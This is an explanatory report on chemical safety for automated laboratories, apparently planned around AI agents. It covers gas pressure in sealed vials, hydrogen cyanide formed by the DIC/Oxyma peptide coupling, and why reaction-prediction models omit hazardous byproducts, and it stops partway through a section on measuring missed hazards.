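Vials for heated reactions are stronger. Chemglass' *Reaction Vials, Pressure Relief, Borosilicate Glass, Trays* lists screw-cap vials whose caps keep the pressure from exceeding 150 psi. Microwave vials have thicker walls, and Chemglass' *Microwave Reaction Vials, Heavy-Wall Type 1 Class A Borosilicate Glass, Complete Packages* gives a design pressure of 20 bar. Biotage (2020) says its microwave vials withstand 30 bar but limits the largest size to 20 bar.

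| Vial or closure | Stated limit | Hydrogen that reaches it in a 2 mL headspace at 25 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary glass, no rating (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory) | 1 atm, as a planning limit | 0.08 mmol |
| Crimp cap with pressure release (Macherey-Nagel) | Opens at about 3 bar | 0.24 mmol |
| Standard cap without relief (MicroSolv) | Fails at or near 10 bar | 0.8 mmol |
| Screw-cap vial with relief cap (Chemglass) | 150 psi (about 10 bar) | 0.8 mmol |
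| Microwave vial (Chemglass) | 20 bar | 1.6 mmol |
| Microwave vial, up to 5 mL (Biotage) | 30 bar | 2.4 mmol |

The 1 mmol in the example would therefore open or break every closure in the table except those on the microwave vials. Those vials can still fail below their rated pressure if the crimp is poor or the glass is scratched. Biotage also designed them for its own microwave synthesizers, and a robot's heating block may lack the controls of those machines. The University of Auckland forbids using one type of screw-top vessel as a pressure reactor because the glass narrows below the seal and can explode there. An agent's procedure needs to name the exact vial and cap, since "sealed vial" could mean any row of the table.

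A relief cap protects the glass by letting gas out. This is a reasonable solution for a little nitrogen, but venting carbon monoxide replaces a pressure hazard with a poisoning hazard.

### Vials that burst from unexpected gas

H2Tools' *Small Glass Vial of Aluminum Hydride Compound Ruptures in Glove Box* describes a closed 20 mL vial that shattered after six weeks on a shelf. It held about 5 grams of an aluminium hydride compound, which probably decomposed slowly and gave off hydrogen. The laboratory had normally kept the material at −35 °C, but it lost its freezer when it changed glove boxes (sealed cabinets with built-in gloves). Because suppliers ship the compound in glass bottles at room temperature, the staff assumed they could store it that way too. A plastic box and the glove box caught the debris, and nobody was hurt.

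By the gas law, even slight decomposition can cause such a failure. If the compound had been pure aluminium hydride, AlH₃, the 5 grams could have released about 6 litres of hydrogen, and about 3% of that would have brought the vial to 10 atm. H2Tools advises calculating how much hydrogen a sample could release before packing it for shipment, and the same calculation would help an agent decide whether to leave a vial sealed. The other lessons from the accident were to store such materials cold, in small amounts and for short periods, and to use plastic containers, which are less likely to shatter. It would be unwise to assume the cap will always fail first, since the glass broke in this accident.

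Gas can also burst a container long after the experiment has ended. UCLA's *Explosion of a closed container with acetone waste from a cooling bath* describes an undergraduate who cooled a reaction with dry ice (solid carbon dioxide) in acetone. Afterwards the cold acetone went into a glass waste container, and someone capped it. Carbon dioxide dissolves well in acetone, and the gas probably escaped as the liquid warmed. The explosion broke several other containers and cut a passing researcher's finger. The acetone was never part of the reaction mixture, so a check of the reaction's products could not have revealed this hazard. UCLA recommends letting such liquids warm under a vented cap.

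In other accounts, the identity of the gas is less certain. *Pressure tube for organic synthesis* (ILPI, 2008) reproduces an e-mail exchange in which a chemist in Singapore reported that an accident with a glass pressure tube had injured two students. The mixture included paraformaldehyde, and someone pointed out in reply that formaldehyde can break down when heated and release carbon monoxide. The investigation was still under way, and its early findings pointed to a lack of hazard analysis.

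### Why opening a vial can be the moment of exposure

A vial that doesn't burst still has all the gas inside. Opening it releases the headspace gas at once, and the sudden drop in pressure brings dissolved gas out of the liquid, as in a shaken bottle of soda. The resulting foam can carry the reaction mixture out of the vial.

The University of Southern California describes a researcher who opened a vial of paraformaldehyde solution at an open bench without eye protection. An unexpected release of gas sprayed the solution into the researcher's face but caused no injury. At the University of Akron, a researcher rushing to a measurement appointment opened an azide reaction before it had cooled. The azide reacted rapidly, and the nitrogen it produced caused an explosion that destroyed the flask. The lowered hood sash shielded the researcher's face and torso. The University of Auckland requires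 sealed vessels to cool to room temperature before anyone handles or opens them.

A small amount of gas matters more when it is released close to someone's face. If a vial released 0.1 mmol of carbon monoxide (about 2.4 mL) and it mixed into the nearest 10 litres of air, the concentration there would briefly reach about 245 ppm.

When a robot uncaps a pressurized vial, nobody is in the way of the spray, but the gas enters the robot's enclosure and the next person to open the door may breathe it. Piercing the septum with a needle can also release gas into the enclosure, and the pressure may push liquid up the needle. A robot on a fixed schedule will open a vial while it is still hot unless the procedure includes cooling time.

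### From one vial to a plate

Suppose that 96 vials, a common number for one plate, each release 0.1 mmol of carbon monoxide. With a 2 mL headspace, the added pressure in each vial is only 1.2 atm. That is slightly above Lawrence Berkeley's planning limit but well below the point at which any of the caps in the table would open or fail. The robot then opens all the vials inside an unventilated enclosure of 1 cubic metre:

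96 × 0.1 mmol = 9.6 mmol

9.6 mmol × 24.5 mL per mmol ≈ 235 mL

235 mL in 1,000,000 mL of air = 235 ppm

That is above NIOSH's ceiling of 200 ppm. *Commission Directive (EU) 2017/164* (2017) sets a short-term limit of 100 ppm, averaged over 15 minutes, and 41 of the vials would be enough to exceed it. In *Carbon monoxide*, the Health Council of the Netherlands (2024) found no usable scientific data on which to base a short-term limit, but it recommended cutting the Dutch limit for a full working day from 20 ppm to 6.4 ppm.

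The concentration in the enclosure is still well below the immediately dangerous level of 1,200 ppm. If the gas then spread evenly through a 50 cubic metre room, the concentration would fall below 5 ppm. The main risk is to a person who leans into the enclosure before the gas has cleared. The margin is much smaller for hydrogen cyanide. The European Commission sets a short-term limit of 4.5 ppm, and two vials releasing 0.1 mmol each would exceed it.

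In a ventilated enclosure, the peak concentration depends on how quickly the gas is released. With fresh air flowing through at 1 cubic metre a minute, the carbon monoxide from all 96 vials would level off at about 4 ppm if it came out evenly over an hour, but would peak at about 150 ppm if it all came out within one minute. These figures assume perfect mixing, and the air next to an open vial would contain more carbon monoxide.

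Real leaks have reached similar levels. Texas Tech University's *Proactive Monitoring in Research Lab Prevents Incident During Carbon Monoxide Leak* describes an exhaust tube that slipped off an instrument during an experiment with carbon monoxide. Detectors in the room showed 120 ppm, and the researchers shut off the flow and left. They had thought the instrument's exhaust was too small to matter.

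Running many vials also makes rare failures likely. If one vial in a thousand bursts, and the failures are independent, a 96-vial plate has about a 9% chance of at least one burst. At that rate, Molecule.one's 12,000 experiments a week would produce 12 bursts on average. The failures may not be independent, though, since one bad pair of ingredients can end up in every vial. One burst could also break neighbouring vials and mix their contents, as the UCLA explosion broke the containers around it.

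### From a plate to the bench

A microlitre-scale reaction that gives off 0.001 mmol of gas produces about 0.024 mL, which nobody is likely to notice. At 10,000 times the scale, the same reaction produces 245 mL.

A larger vessel does not lower the pressure if the liquid, gas and headspace all grow in proportion, and the energy stored in the compressed gas increases with the volume. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory explains how to calculate this energy from the pressure and volume. The 2 mL headspace at 13.2 atm stores about 3.5 joules, roughly the energy of a full drinks can falling one metre. At the same pressure, a 2 litre headspace stores about 3,500 joules.

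Larger mixtures also cool more slowly. A vessel ten times as wide and ten times as tall holds a thousand times as much liquid but has only a hundred times as much surface to lose heat through. A reaction that stays near room temperature in a small vial can therefore run away in a flask, even with the same ingredients and proportions.

UC Santa Barbara's *Parr Bomb Explosion* describes a researcher who scaled up an experiment in a steel pressure vessel without assessing the hazards of the larger amounts. The vessel's emergency relief disk blew out and cracked the roof panel of the fume hood. The laboratory was empty. Lawrence Berkeley tells chemists to reconsider the risk of overpressure whenever they change the scale, temperature, reagents or speed of addition. An agent looking for a better yield may change several of these in every round, so each new plan has to include the pressure calculation.

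## Why was hydrogen cyanide from a common peptide coupling reported only in 2019?

A peptide is a chain of amino acids. Chemists usually build one by adding amino acids one at a time. Each addition, called a coupling, joins the carboxylic acid group of one amino acid to the amine group of another. The two groups barely react until something activates the acid. One of the most popular ways to activate it is to use DIC (diisopropylcarbodiimide) with Oxyma (also sold as OxymaPure). DIC activates the acid first. Oxyma then replaces DIC on the acid, forming an intermediate that reacts readily with the amine and largely avoids racemisation, the conversion of an amino acid into a mixture of its left- and right-handed forms.

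In 2019 McFarland and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly reported that DIC and Oxyma can also react with each other and release hydrogen cyanide. By then chemists had known the pair for ten years and used it widely, by hand and on automated synthesisers.

### A replacement chosen for safety

Carbodiimides such as DIC have been used since the 1960s, normally with a second reagent to improve the result. For a long time that reagent was a benzotriazole such as HOBt, which is explosive when dry. In *Oxyma* (2009), Subirós-Funosas and colleagues proposed the compound Oxyma as a replacement with a lower risk of explosion. Oxyma outperformed HOBt in both manual and automated synthesis, and large drug companies were moving away from benzotriazoles anyway.

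The safety tests covered Oxyma by itself. The OxymaPure website's safety page reports that neither impact nor friction set it off, and that it reached 61 bar in a pressure test where HOBt reached 178 bar. For DIC, Erny, Lundqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Minimizing HCN in DIC/Oxyma mediated amide bond forming reactions*, cite a 2018 comparison that put it among the preferred coupling reagents for process safety. Both assessments were reasonable for the individual reagents, but the hydrogen cyanide forms only when the two are combined.

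### How the two reagents release hydrogen cyanide

DIC activates a carboxylic acid by reacting with its acidic O–H group. Oxyma has an acidic O–H group too, so DIC can react with it in much the same way, forming a linear adduct (two molecules joined into one). Oxyma also carries a cyano group, a carbon atom triple-bonded to nitrogen. In the adduct, a nitrogen atom from DIC bonds to the carbon holding the cyano group, which closes the chain into a five-membered ring. The ring then expels the cyano group as cyanide, which picks up a proton to become hydrogen cyanide. The remaining ring is an oxadiazole, and one molecule of it forms for every molecule of hydrogen cyanide.

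The oxadiazole and the hydrogen cyanide are side products, so counting atoms in the intended reaction would not have revealed them. The coupling itself converts DIC into a urea byproduct.

Gui, Adjiman and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the Most Kinetically Influential Reaction Pathway Driving the Generation of HCN*, describe how the Lilly chemists identified the ring using mass spectrometry, which weighs molecules, and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which shows how a molecule's atoms are connected. The adduct broke down too quickly to be seen at room temperature, but the chemists detected it by NMR after cooling the mixture to −30 °C. They also found less hydrogen cyanide than oxadiazole in the liquid, and Erny and colleagues suggest that the missing hydrogen cyanide had escaped into the vapour above it.

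### Hydrogen cyanide in working couplings

The Lilly experiments had no amine in the mixture. Albericio, whose group had introduced Oxyma, pointed this out with coworkers and suggested that the problem might be smaller in a real coupling, where an amine is always present. The objection was fair because the amine uses up the activated acid.

Erny and colleagues, most of them at the peptide manufacturer PolyPeptide, tested it with a coupling on solid support in DMF (dimethylformamide), the standard solvent. On solid support, the growing peptide is fixed to small plastic beads, and chemists wash everything else away after each step. They tracked the oxadiazole, which absorbs ultraviolet light and is easy to detect by liquid chromatography, instead of measuring the gas.

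They concluded that hydrogen cyanide always forms when the pair is used on solid support in DMF. Less than 1% of the Oxyma had reacted this way by the time a colour test showed that the coupling was complete. This loss matters little for yield, but at manufacturing scale it produces an appreciable amount of a very toxic gas, and a peptide of 30 amino acids needs about 30 couplings. The experiments used only one amino acid, a protected form of serine, which is limited evidence for "always". However, the Lilly group had seen the same side reaction with alanine and leucine, and its rate with leucine was similar. OxymaPure's safety page attributes the hydrogen cyanide to mixtures without a carboxylic acid, which these results contradict.

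None of these studies reported the concentration of hydrogen cyanide in the air. Erny and colleagues left gas measurements to future work, so it is hard to say how much of it people working near a synthesiser have breathed.

### Attempts to reduce it

Erny and colleagues first tried other solvents. The best was a mixture of N-butylpyrrolidinone and ethyl acetate, in which about an eighth as much Oxyma was converted as in DMF, and the coupling was faster. But none of the solvents stopped the side reaction completely, and the benefit also depended on the proportions of the reagents, so changing the solvent alone is not a dependable fix. A safety result for one combination of solvent and reagent proportions may not apply to another.

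The researchers also added dimethyl trisulfide, a scavenger that converts hydrogen cyanide into the less hazardous methyl thiocyanate. This lowered the amount of hydrogen cyanide in solution without slowing the coupling. Stopping the reaction promptly also helps, because the side reaction continues after the coupling has finished. A synthesiser that runs every step for a fixed time can't do this without a signal that the coupling is complete.

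Another approach was to change the order of addition. Manne, El-Faham and Albericio found in *Minimizing side reactions during amide formation using DIC and oxymapure* that about 1% of the Oxyma formed the adduct in a practical synthesis, and that the later gas-releasing step could be minimised or even suppressed. In the protocol that Gui and colleagues describe, DIC activates the amino acid first and the Oxyma is added last. This order makes racemisation more likely, which Oxyma is used to prevent.

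In *Computer-aided solvent design for suppressing HCN generation in amino acid activation*, Gui, Armstrong and colleagues (2022) used quantum-chemical calculations to search for solvents that would slow the side reaction. They did not yet consider whether those solvents would also slow the coupling.

### Replacing DIC with TBEC

Replacing DIC with a different carbodiimide was the more complete solution. In *Tert-Butylethylcarbodiimide as an Efficient Substitute for Diisopropylcarbodiimide in Solid-Phase Peptide Synthesis* (2022), Manne and colleagues traced the side reaction to the size of the carbon groups at the two ends of the carbodiimide molecule. With very bulky groups at both ends, the reagent does not activate the acid properly. The medium-sized groups in DIC lead to the oxadiazole and hydrogen cyanide. With slimmer groups, the adduct closes into a different ring, an oxadiazine, and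 no hydrogen cyanide forms. TBEC (tert-butylethylcarbodiimide), which has one bulky end and one slim end, produced no hydrogen cyanide and gave higher yields and less racemisation than DIC.

Pawlas, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Elevating 1-tert-Butyl-3-ethylcarbodiimide (TBEC) as a Reagent for Sustainable Peptide Synthesis*, then examined what a manufacturer would want to know before switching to TBEC, including its cost, its own hazards and the effect of its impurities. Couplings in the solvent mixture that Erny and colleagues had favoured worked well whatever the quality of the TBEC. Other groups have since used TBEC, including Fantoni, Orlandin and colleagues (2024), in *Solid phase peptide synthesis using side-chain unprotected arginine and histidine*. *Sustainable Fragment Peptide Synthesis (SFPS)*, published in 2026, also uses it, and explains that chemists still add Oxyma because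 carbodiimide couplings are too slow without any.

Suppliers and industry groups now warn about the original pair. Sigma-Aldrich's product page for *Oxyma Pure, Novabiochem®* says that DIC and Oxyma can generate hydrogen cyanide and recommends TBEC instead. OxymaPure advises large manufacturers to consider a scavenger or a wet scrubber, which washes the gas out of exhaust air. The safety page of the ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Peptide Synthesis* guide lists the hazard under a heading that misspells Oxyma as "OPTIMA", though the text below it uses the correct name.

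The warning has not reached everyone. In 2023, *Fast Solution-Phase and Liquid-Phase Peptide Syntheses (SolPSS and LPPS)* still called DIC with Oxyma the benchmark in peptide synthesis, partly for its "excellent safety profile". Sigma-Aldrich's page describes the pair as particularly effective in microwave-assisted synthesis just before it gives the warning. An agent searching the literature for a good coupling method could easily find the recommendation and miss the hazard.

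### What a calculation showed afterwards

Gui and colleagues used density functional theory, a standard method of quantum chemistry, to work out how the adduct breaks down. This method estimates the energy barrier at each step of a reaction, and a lower barrier means a faster step. The group found that the adduct forms quickly and reversibly, so the slower ring closure controls how fast hydrogen cyanide appears.

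The easiest route had an overall barrier of 21.7 kilocalories per mole, low enough to cross at room temperature. The calculations also showed a second route, not mentioned in the experimental papers, that produces a six-membered ring and hydrogen cyanide, with a barrier of about 29 kilocalories per mole. At 20 °C the first route would be a few hundred thousand times faster, so the second should contribute very little of the hydrogen cyanide.

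The two possible rings contain the same atoms, which makes them hard to tell apart by experiment. Gui and colleagues therefore calculated the NMR signals that each should give and compared them with the Lilly measurements. The average error was 2.8 units for the five-membered ring and 3.9 for the six-membered one. The difference is modest, but it supports the same ring as the barriers do. The Lilly chemists had also proposed that one of the adduct's nitrogen atoms closes the ring, but the calculations favoured the other.

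### Could anyone have caught it before 2019?

None of these chemists explains why the discovery took ten years, so the reasons have to be inferred from how people do this chemistry. The most likely reason is that nothing went visibly wrong. The couplings worked, and the colour test that chemists use to follow them shows only whether any free amine is left. Analysis of the finished peptide would not have revealed the oxadiazole, which washes off the beads with the used solvent. The hydrogen cyanide would have gone into the waste or up the fume hood, and many people cannot smell it.

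The calculation could in principle have come before the discovery, since the main methods that Gui and colleagues cite all date from 2010 or earlier. But Gui and colleagues started from an adduct and a ring that the Lilly group had already identified, and they could check their results against measured signals. Someone working in advance would first have had to suspect this particular reaction. A mixture of DIC, Oxyma, amino acid, amine and solvent contains ten pairs of ingredients, most of which can combine in more than one way, and the products can react further. It seems unlikely that anyone would have picked DIC and Oxyma, which both had good safety records, for months of study.

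Software could now check all ten pairs with much less human effort, and an AI agent could be required to run this check before using a new mixture. But an error of 3 kilocalories per mole, which is not unusual for this type of calculation, changes the predicted rate at room temperature more than a hundredfold. A check cautious enough to allow for such errors would also flag many reactions that don't matter in practice.

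An earlier reaction offered a clue. *OxymaPure Coupling Reagents* (Manne, de la Torre and colleagues, 2020) describes HONM, a related compound that the same group had reported in 2010. HONM reacted directly with DIC to form an adduct, and this used up so much DIC that coupling yields were very poor. HONM has no cyano group, so its adduct could not release cyanide. A chemist who wondered whether Oxyma might also react with DIC, and what would then happen to its cyano group, could have predicted hydrogen cyanide. That is much easier to see in hindsight, and in 2010 the reaction looked like a yield problem.

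A rule that flagged every cyano group would have flagged Oxyma, but it would also have had a high false-positive rate. Acetonitrile, one of the most common laboratory solvents, has a cyano group and does not normally release hydrogen cyanide. To avoid such false positives, a rule would have to check for a cyano group, an acidic O–H group and a carbodiimide together, and nobody had a reason to write one before 2019.

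The most realistic check was probably to test the two reagents together without the amino acid and analyse everything in the liquid. Both the Lilly and PolyPeptide groups found that the side reaction shows up clearly under those conditions. A hydrogen cyanide sensor in the exhaust of a large synthesiser might also have worked, without anyone having to guess the chemistry, but we can't tell from the published studies whether enough gas would have reached it to trigger the alarm.

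There was a similar delay with Oxyma-B, a close relative of Oxyma that Albericio's group introduced as an additive in 2014. Eight years later, *Carbodiimide-Mediated Beckmann Rearrangement of Oxyma-B as a Side Reaction in Peptide Synthesis* (Orlandin, Guryanov and colleagues, 2022) reported that carbodiimides can rearrange it into a different compound.

Records of successful couplings would not have helped a prediction model either. A typical entry lists the amino acid, the amine, DIC, Oxyma, the solvent and the peptide produced. It usually omits even the urea that forms in every coupling, so a side product from less than 1% of the Oxyma is unlikely to be recorded. Patent data have the same gap. A model trained on thousands of such entries would learn that DIC and Oxyma reliably make peptides, and more entries would reinforce that prediction without adding information about the gas. Even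 a model that tracks every atom, such as FlowER, could predict hydrogen cyanide only if it evaluated a reaction between DIC and Oxyma.

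## Why do most reaction-prediction models leave byproducts out?

Most reaction-prediction models predict only one product because their training records list only one. A typical record of a peptide coupling, for example, omits the urea byproduct. The SMILES format can include byproducts because a dot separates molecules within a string, so `CCOC(C)=O.O` is ethyl acetate plus water. A model could learn to write such strings from records that include byproducts, but the public collections contain few of them.

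### How a standard predictor works

*Molecular Transformer* (Schwaller, Laino and colleagues, 2018) applied the translation approach to SMILES, with the reactants and reagents as input and the product as output. *Towards improving chemical synthesis planning assistants* (Andronov, 2026) describes how the approach inspired many later models, and researchers still build on the original.

The software splits the input into tokens, most of which stand for one atom, bond or bracket. The network's encoder represents how the tokens relate to one another, and its decoder writes the product one token at a time. Before writing each token, the decoder assigns a probability to every possible choice, based on the input and the tokens already written. Training adjusts about 12 million numerical settings so that the network assigns higher probabilities to the recorded products.

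Acetic acid and ethanol, `CC(=O)O.CCO`, react to form ethyl acetate, `CCOC(C)=O`, and water. After the last character of the ester, the decoder can produce either a token that ends the answer or a dot that starts another molecule. If the training records of such reactions stop at the ester, training makes the ending token far more probable, and the model leaves out the water however well it has learned the chemistry of esters.

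Researchers score these models by top-k accuracy, which is how often the recorded product is among a model's first k answers. On a benchmark of about 480,000 patent reactions, 40,000 of them set aside for testing, the Molecular Transformer's first answer matched the recorded product 88.6% of the time, and its first five answers included it 94.2% of the time. The model also gives each answer a confidence score, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens. Given one correct and one incorrect prediction, the correct one has the higher score about 89% of the time. A high score is therefore decent evidence that the main product is right, but it isn't evidence about byproducts.

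This kind of scoring can mark a model wrong because of a byproduct. In a test on 80 reactions, the model named the recorded product for 87.5%. In one of its misses, it named the main product correctly, but the record also listed hydrogen chloride as a byproduct. Schwaller and colleagues doubted that entry, because hydrogen chloride would have reacted with the excess amine. Exact matching would likewise give zero to a model that correctly listed water alongside the ester if the record listed only the ester.

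Schwaller and colleagues also checked whether the model performed "alchemy", such as turning fluorine into bromine. They blocked it from writing any element absent from the input, and its accuracy did not change, so it had already learned not to invent elements. However, this test only catches new elements, so a prediction that leaves out half the input atoms would still pass.

### What the patent records omit

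Most public reaction data come from US patents. Daniel Lowe used software to extract the reactions from the patents' text and published them in 2012 as the USPTO dataset. Andronov notes that organic chemists often record only the product that interests them, and text extraction cannot recover a byproduct that the patent never mentioned.

*CompleteRXN* (Vogel, Noordsij and colleagues, 2026) found that about 4.8% of the USPTO reactions balance. The average record is missing 8.9 atoms, including 2.5 carbon atoms. *Reaction rebalancing* (Phan, Weinbauer and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of Reaxys, a large, manually curated commercial database, in which fewer than 12% of single-step reactions balanced.

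More records of the same kind would probably not help much, because whether a record leaves out byproducts depends on the type of reaction. Vogel and colleagues sorted part of the dataset by reaction template, a pattern that describes which bonds change. About 96% of the templates were consistently unbalanced, 3% were consistently balanced and under 1% were mixed. If chemists left out byproducts at random, a model could learn about a gas from the records that included it, but most templates have no such records.

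*A Unified View of Deep Learning for Reaction and Retrosynthesis Prediction* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as predicting a set of products, but notes that in practice the set has one member because public benchmarks record only the main product. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Polar Mechanistic Reaction Prediction* (2025) warns that models trained on unbalanced reactions can make unbalanced predictions.

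### Why hydrogen is especially easy to lose

SMILES usually leaves hydrogen atoms implicit, so a reaction can lose hydrogen without losing a single written atom. This line turns ethanol into acetaldehyde:

`CCO>>CC=O`

The strings for ethanol and acetaldehyde both show two carbons and one oxygen, but ethanol has six hydrogens and acetaldehyde has four. A program has to fill in the implicit hydrogens to find this difference, because the strings don't show them. When a molecule loses carbon monoxide, by contrast, a C and an O disappear from the string.

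Knowing that hydrogen is missing from a reaction record doesn't show where it went. Some catalysts release it from alcohols as a gas, while an oxidant would turn it into water. If the record omits the oxidant, the two reactions look identical in the data.

Software can fail to recognise hydrogen gas even when someone writes it down. Vogel and colleagues hired chemistry students to complete a sample of equations to check their reference answers. For one reaction, two students gave the right answer, but the scoring program rejected it because they had written molecular hydrogen in a form of SMILES it did not handle.

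### Why the second guess is not a byproduct

When a predictor returns ten answers, all ten are candidates for the main product, so the lower-ranked ones don't list the other substances in the vial. The software generates them with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial strings at each step and then ranks the finished ones.

A model's candidate answers share a fixed amount of probability. If the model gives ethyl acetate 97%, at most 3% remains for all other answers, including water, even though the reaction makes water whenever it makes the ester. A low rank or probability therefore doesn't indicate how much of a byproduct the reaction makes, and a higher top-5 accuracy doesn't mean a model is better at finding byproducts.

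Lower-ranked predictions are more useful for finding side products. *ASKCOS* (2025), which describes an open-source suite for planning syntheses, gives an example in which the second and third predictions had probabilities of 0.0273 and 0.0001. One was a molecule that had not been hydrolyzed, and the other formed when a different nitrogen atom attacked. Either could turn up as an impurity. The suite's impurity module collects such predictions and also runs the predictor on new combinations, including subsets of the reactants and mixtures with the solvent.

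Testing subsets is promising because they would include DIC and Oxyma without the amino acid, but the predictor would still output only one main product for each subset. Even if it predicted that the pair reacts, it could output the oxadiazole ring and leave out the hydrogen cyanide.

### Balancing the atoms

The simplest repair is the subtraction used for baking soda and vinegar, with the predicted product in place of the known one. Suppose an agent plans to treat 2-phenylethanol, an alcohol, with a catalyst, and the predictor returns toluene:

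| | Carbon | Hydrogen | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-phenylethanol | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Toluene | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Remainder | 1 | 2 | 1 |

One molecule of formaldehyde, CH₂O, fits the remainder exactly. So does one molecule of carbon monoxide plus one of hydrogen:

CH₂O = CO + H₂ (in atoms)

Some known catalysts remove formaldehyde from alcohols and others release carbon monoxide and hydrogen, so both outcomes are realistic. Counting atoms shows that something is missing, but not which of these byproducts it is.

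The two outcomes pose different hazards in the laboratory and require different gas sensors. Formaldehyde is toxic, but much of it may dissolve or turn into a solid polymer. Carbon monoxide and hydrogen mostly stay in the headspace, and each molecule of alcohol produces two molecules of gas. At 25 °C, 1 mmol of the alcohol would add about 24.5 atm to a 2 mL headspace, twice the rise in the earlier hydrogen example. A cautious check would list every plausible combination and plan for the worst one, though this would raise some false alarms about carbon monoxide.

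The remainder is also only as accurate as the information used to calculate it. If the alcohol actually loses water to form styrene, C₈H₈, the remainder is H₂O and there is no toxic gas. If oxygen from the air takes part, the missing atoms could leave as carbon dioxide and water.

A missing reactant can produce a false alarm too. Phan and colleagues give the example of a record in which ethyl acetate becomes acetic acid. The reaction also consumes water and produces ethanol, a liquid, but the record omits both. Subtracting acetic acid from ethyl acetate therefore leaves C₂H₄, the formula of ethylene, a flammable gas.

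### Software that completes the equation

Phan and colleagues built a program called SynRBL to repair reaction databases. If the carbon atoms already balance, it searches a library of small molecules and ions for combinations that account for the other unbalanced atoms. It selects the combination that needs the fewest rules and breaks ties in favour of ions. When dibromobutane becomes butyne, for example, two hydrogens and two bromines are left over. These could form hydrogen and bromine gas or two molecules of hydrogen bromide, and the tie-break selects hydrogen bromide, written as ions.

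If carbon is missing, SynRBL compares structures instead of formulas. It finds the largest piece shared by the reactant and product, takes the leftover fragment, and applies rules to repair the broken bond. This lets it avoid mistakes such as the ethylene one.

One of SynRBL's rules could hide a hazard. If the search produces hydrogen gas and the reactants include neither an alkali metal nor a hydride, SynRBL adds oxygen to the reactants and changes the hydrogen to water. This makes sense for old records, which often lack the oxidant. But if an agent planned to release hydrogen from ethanol with a catalyst, the rule would list water instead of the flammable gas.

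On five test sets, SynRBL balanced 89.8% to 99.8% of the reactions, and the first author, a chemist, judged 90.9% to 99.1% of its answers chemically correct. It did less well on 171,913 balanced Reaxys reactions from which the group had removed molecules. SynRBL proposed an answer for 76% of them, and 80% of those answers matched the original, so it recovered about 61% overall. The 61% is probably an underestimate, because only exact matches counted and the deletions were harsher than the gaps in real records.

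SynRBL's accuracy on the Reaxys reactions also depended on what was missing. About 98% of its answers were correct when the carbon already balanced, but only 53% were correct when it had to use its structural method. Hydrogen and hydrogen chloride contain no carbon, so reactions missing them can fall in the easier category, while reactions missing carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide or hydrogen cyanide belong in the harder one. SynRBL also performs poorly on rearrangements and ring-forming reactions, and the step that releases hydrogen cyanide from DIC and Oxyma forms a ring.

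Other groups have trained models to predict the molecules missing from reaction records. Zhang, Arun and Lapkin (2024), in *Completing and Balancing Database Excerpted Chemical Reactions*, combined a language model of this kind with balancing rules. According to Phan and colleagues, its accuracy ranged from 100% for short SMILES strings to 8.2% for larger molecules. The low accuracy on larger molecules matters less for gases, because their SMILES strings are short.

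Vogel and colleagues went further in 2026. They matched 206,423 incomplete patent records to balanced equations and retrained the Molecular Transformer on about 80% of these pairs. The balanced versions came from the data behind the atom-tracking model FlowER. In a check of 53 of them, 51 agreed with at least one chemistry student's independent answer. The group also added a constraint that prevents the model from ending its answer until the atoms balance, with the exception of hydrogen. They tested the model with and without the constraint, alongside SynRBL:

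| Test reactions | Constrained model | Without the constraint | SynRBL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 99.3% | 98.0% | 52.4% |
| Types of reaction kept out of training | 97.3% | 94.3% | 44.3% |
| Least like the training data, with more atoms missing | 91.7% | 83.3% | 35.1% |

The figures show how often each method matched the reference equation. They somewhat understate SynRBL's performance, because it balanced 90% of the random selection and sometimes gave a plausible alternative to the reference equation. They also leave out reactions containing symbols that the trained model cannot write. With those included, the constrained model scored 93.8% on the random selection and 82.2% on the hardest set.

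Performance fell sharply on the 882,357 patent records outside the benchmark. The constrained model produced balanced equations for only 49% of them and SynRBL for 75%, and nobody knows how many of those equations are correct. Of the constrained model's readable but unbalanced answers, 96% were wrong only in the number of hydrogens. The constraint does not cover hydrogen because implicit atoms are hard to count while the model is still writing the string.

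A balanced equation can also contain the right atoms in the wrong molecules. Chemists often use sodium hydride to help join an alcohol to a molecule containing bromine. The atoms left over are one sodium, one bromine and two hydrogens, which leave as sodium bromide and hydrogen gas. SynRBL often lists sodium hydride and hydrogen bromide instead, though these would react with each other to give sodium bromide and hydrogen. A hazard check that searched such an answer for H₂ would miss the gas. Errors of this type made up 61% of SynRBL's mistakes in one group of 14,847 benchmark reactions.

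The constrained model makes such mistakes too. Vogel and colleagues tested it on difficult reactions from a separate benchmark, and it matched 55% of the reference equations. Phan, Nguyen Song and Stadler (2026) had assembled that benchmark in *SynRXN* from SynRBL's answers, which they checked by hand. In one ring-forming reaction, the model predicted methane, a flammable gas, where the reference had methanol, which Vogel and colleagues thought more plausible. In an amide coupling, however, they preferred the model's answer, in which the coupling reagent was used up, to the reference, in which the reagent was unchanged and water formed.

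Agreement between the two methods is a better guide to whether an answer is correct than either method's confidence. On the random selection, the methods agreed for 52% of the reactions, and 99.9% of the shared answers matched the reference. On the hardest set, they agreed for 38%, and 99.5% of the shared answers matched. A laboratory could therefore give more weight to equations on which both methods agree and send the rest to a chemist. For the uncurated patent records, about 70% of the reactions would go to a chemist.

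These methods complete equations from a recorded main product, but before an experiment an agent has only a predicted one. If a predictor is right 88.6% of the time and a completion model 99.3% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be right for about 88% of reactions. That estimate assumes familiar chemistry and counts every missing molecule equally, whether it is water or carbon monoxide.

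## How often do prediction models miss a hazardous product?

Two error rates describe how well a check finds hazards. The false-negative rate is the share of hazardous reactions that the check passes as safe, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless reactions that it flags as hazardous. Developers of reaction-prediction models rarely report either rate, because ordinary accuracy counts a wrongly predicted ester and a missed toxic gas as the same kind of error.

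*Predicting potentially hazardous chemical reactions using an explainable neural network* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2021) was an early paper to measure directly how often existing predictors missed a hazardous product listed in the records. The Molecular Transformer missed 83% of the hazards. The group also trained classifiers that each predicted only whether one particular hazardous product would form, and the best kind missed 9%. The test did not cover hydrogen, carbon monoxide or hydrogen cyanide, so these figures are weak evidence of how often predictors miss the gases of most concern to an automated laboratory.

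### How the group built the test

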